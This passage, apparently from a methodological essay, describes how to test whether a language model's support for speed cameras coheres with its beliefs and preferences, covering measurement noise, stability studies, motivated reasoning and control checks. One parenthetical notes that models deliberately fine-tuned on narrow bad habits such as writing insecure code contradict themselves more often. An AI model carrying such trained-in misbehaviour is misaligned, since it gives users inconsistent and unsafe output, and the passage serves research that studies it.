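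Noise in measuring a numerical belief also makes its influence on support look weaker. If the effects the model believes in vary across roads with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each measurement has a random error of 7 points, the estimated influence will be about 18% too small. Averaging 20 independent measurements of each belief reduces this bias to about 1%.

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how stable models' answers are. Graham and colleagues sampled answers to 175 questions 20 times each and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. They chose questions that were clear and either had high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. The 16 ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. (Models that developers had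 deliberately trained on narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code, contradicted themselves much more often.)

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found much more inconsistency. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and had a language model write variants of each, giving seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. Each model tested then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A consistent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, models did so across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, although they ranked the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them with each other.

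The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Graham and colleagues excluded questions on which a coherent model might be indifferent, while Ajayi and colleagues forced choices between unrelated outcomes, where near-indifference is likely. Questions about speed cameras fall between these extremes, so the experimenter should estimate noise from the camera questions themselves. Questions like the one about drunk driving are still useful as a check, because a model that contradicts itself on those is too unstable for its camera results to mean much.

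Ajayi and colleagues' standard is also very strict. They made 20 comparisons for each pair, so a single answer can make a case fail. Suppose a coherent model's true chance of choosing an outcome rises from 45% to 50% when the outcome improves. If it gave 20 independent answers about each version, there would be about a one in three chance that it chose the outcome less often in the better version. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which made the answers less random than this, but also means that the 20 comparisons may contain little more information than two, one for each order. The camera test should use an ordinary temperature and different phrasings.

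Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the improvements influenced the choices by shuffling the labels of the seven versions 200 times and repeating their analysis. With the correct labels, their predictions ranked a chosen case above a rejected one 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% with shuffled labels. The shuffled figure is above 50% because some of the unrelated outcomes were easier to beat than others. In the camera test, shuffling the believed effects among the roads would similarly show how well the formula predicts support when belief plays no part.

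The experimenter can simulate a coherent model to estimate how many conflicts one would appear to have, which shuffling doesn't show. The simulated model follows the support formula exactly, but its reported beliefs, preferences and choices vary as much as the real model's answers do when the experimenter repeats a question about the same road. Estimating this variation from how badly the formula fits across roads instead would count real incoherence as noise. Running the simulation 1,000 times on the same 40 roads gives a range for the number of apparent conflicts that noise alone can produce.

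Reasoning can also change the result. When Ajayi and colleagues turned it on, the share of cases that met their standard rose from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 nano but fell from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5. The experimenter should therefore run the camera test with and without reasoning. If conflicts disappear when the model reasons, it probably failed to combine its beliefs and preferences when it answered without reasoning.

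### When dislike lowers the estimate

This approach assumes that a model's belief about how well cameras work is independent of its preference for or against them. But a model might rate cameras as ineffective because it disfavors them. The formula would then attribute the rejection to the low estimate, and the results would not show the conflict.

People seem to do this. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less they expected it to do any good and the more harm they expected from it. Ditto told Andy Murdock of the University of California's newsroom that almost everyone who thinks torture is wrong, for example, also thinks it doesn't work. But influence can also run the other way. Houck, McFarland and colleagues, in *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action*, report six studies in which beliefs about whether torture works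 helped explain support for it. A correlation between disliking cameras and doubting that they work therefore can't show which caused the other.

The evidence on language models is less direct. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether moral judgments affect ratings that should not depend on morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar and a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages 9.29. The effect on grammar ratings appeared mainly in openly available models. Ratings of economic value also followed morality in some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, when the sentences described a good or bad deed near an object such as a watch. That result is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for the economic value of the sentence, so a model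 might reasonably have rated the deed instead of the watch.

Pate and colleagues found little sign that models copy human motivated reasoning. No model's opinions changed across conditions in a way that closely matched the human results in any of the four experiments. However, most of those experiments tried to motivate people through party loyalty or polarized politics. A model without a party has little reason to respond as a loyal Democrat would, but it could still underrate a policy it dislikes for other reasons.

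The camera test therefore needs its own checks. One is to vary whether slower traffic is desirable while keeping the mechanism the same. The experimenter asks how much a camera would reduce the average speed on a road used by ambulances. In one version, slower traffic would let ambulances pull out of a side street sooner. In the other, it would delay them. Passing drivers don't know about either effect, so the camera should slow them equally. If a model doubts that cameras slow traffic, it should give the same estimate in both versions. If it expresses doubt only to justify rejecting cameras, it would predict little slowing when slowing helps and a lot when it does harm.

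A second check keeps the effect the same and changes how objectionable the camera is. The prompt describes two cameras that drivers can't tell apart, one that deletes its photographs of law-abiding drivers and one that stores them. Suppose the model estimates an effect of 0.40 for the first camera and 0.15 for the second, and rejects the second, which it values at −$100,000 in itself. Using the 0.15 estimate, the margin is 0.15 × $500,000 − $100,000 = −$25,000, and the rejection looks coherent. Using the 0.40 estimate, the margin is 0.40 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $100,000, and the model should support the camera. The experimenter should report both calculations, because the model may have acted on the lower estimate, which would make its choice consistent with that estimate even though its two estimates are inconsistent with each other.

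The experimenter can also present the same invented trial data under different labels. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table of made-up results, which for some concerned a skin cream and for others a gun-control measure. At a glance the table suggested one conclusion, but the correct calculation supported the opposite. For the camera test, the same table could describe a speed camera or a road coating. If a model calculates correctly for the coating but repeatedly misses the same benefit for the camera, something about cameras is affecting how it interprets the evidence.

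Comparing the model's estimates with real trials can also reveal errors, but not their cause. An estimate that cameras do nothing conflicts with the studies in the Cochrane review, but the model may have learned it from people who dislike cameras and wrote that they don't work. The experimenter should compare estimates for several measures, such as better lighting and lower speed limits, to see whether the model underrates mainly those it objects to.

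Even a pattern of that kind can be misleading. Most models that Lee and colleagues tested were more accurate when economic results favored government intervention. This could reflect a general expectation that interventions work, learned from the evidence in their training, rather than wishful thinking. Among published results that matched one side's expectations, 57.7% favored intervention, as did 59.5% of the models' predictions. The difference in accuracy also ranged from 20.2 percentage points in health care to 1.0 in trade, so a test that covered only one kind of policy could badly misjudge a model's general tendency.

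### Results that would justify a verdict of incoherence

Suppose a model values the end at $500,000 and the camera itself at −$100,000. On 30 of the 40 roads, it estimates the camera's effect at 0.40 or more, so the margin in the camera's favor is at least $100,000 on each. These estimates fall within the range found in the trials, and they hardly change when the camera stores photographs or when slower traffic becomes unwelcome. Yet on 24 of those 30 roads, the model rejects the camera in most of its answers, whatever the phrasing or order. In 95% of the simulations, a coherent model with the same amount of noise appears to do this on at most three roads.

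A verdict of preference incoherence also requires ruling out the other explanations. The model takes a side rather than refusing, and it supports removing cameras that are already there. Telling it that the council can't spend the money on anything else doesn't change its answer. Measuring its objections separately on each of the 24 roads still gives about −$100,000. It also rejects the camera when the prompt gives an effect of 0.40, although it uses that figure correctly in other questions and rates it as credible. Together, these results would justify the verdict, because neither the model's causal beliefs nor its other measured preferences explain what it supports.

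If the model supported the cameras once it had time to reason, or once the prompt gave it the 20-point rule, its original answers would still conflict with its beliefs and preferences. But the conflict would probably come from a failure to combine them, and the preferences themselves could be coherent.

The case for incoherence would be stronger if the model also reversed its choices on a single road. For example, it might support a camera when it accepts a stated effect of 0.25 but reject the same camera when it accepts 0.50, with the goal, the cost and the treatment of photographs unchanged. If the model prefers fewer crashes, no fixed objection to cameras, however strong, can explain that pattern. The experimenter can see the conflict without assigning dollar values.
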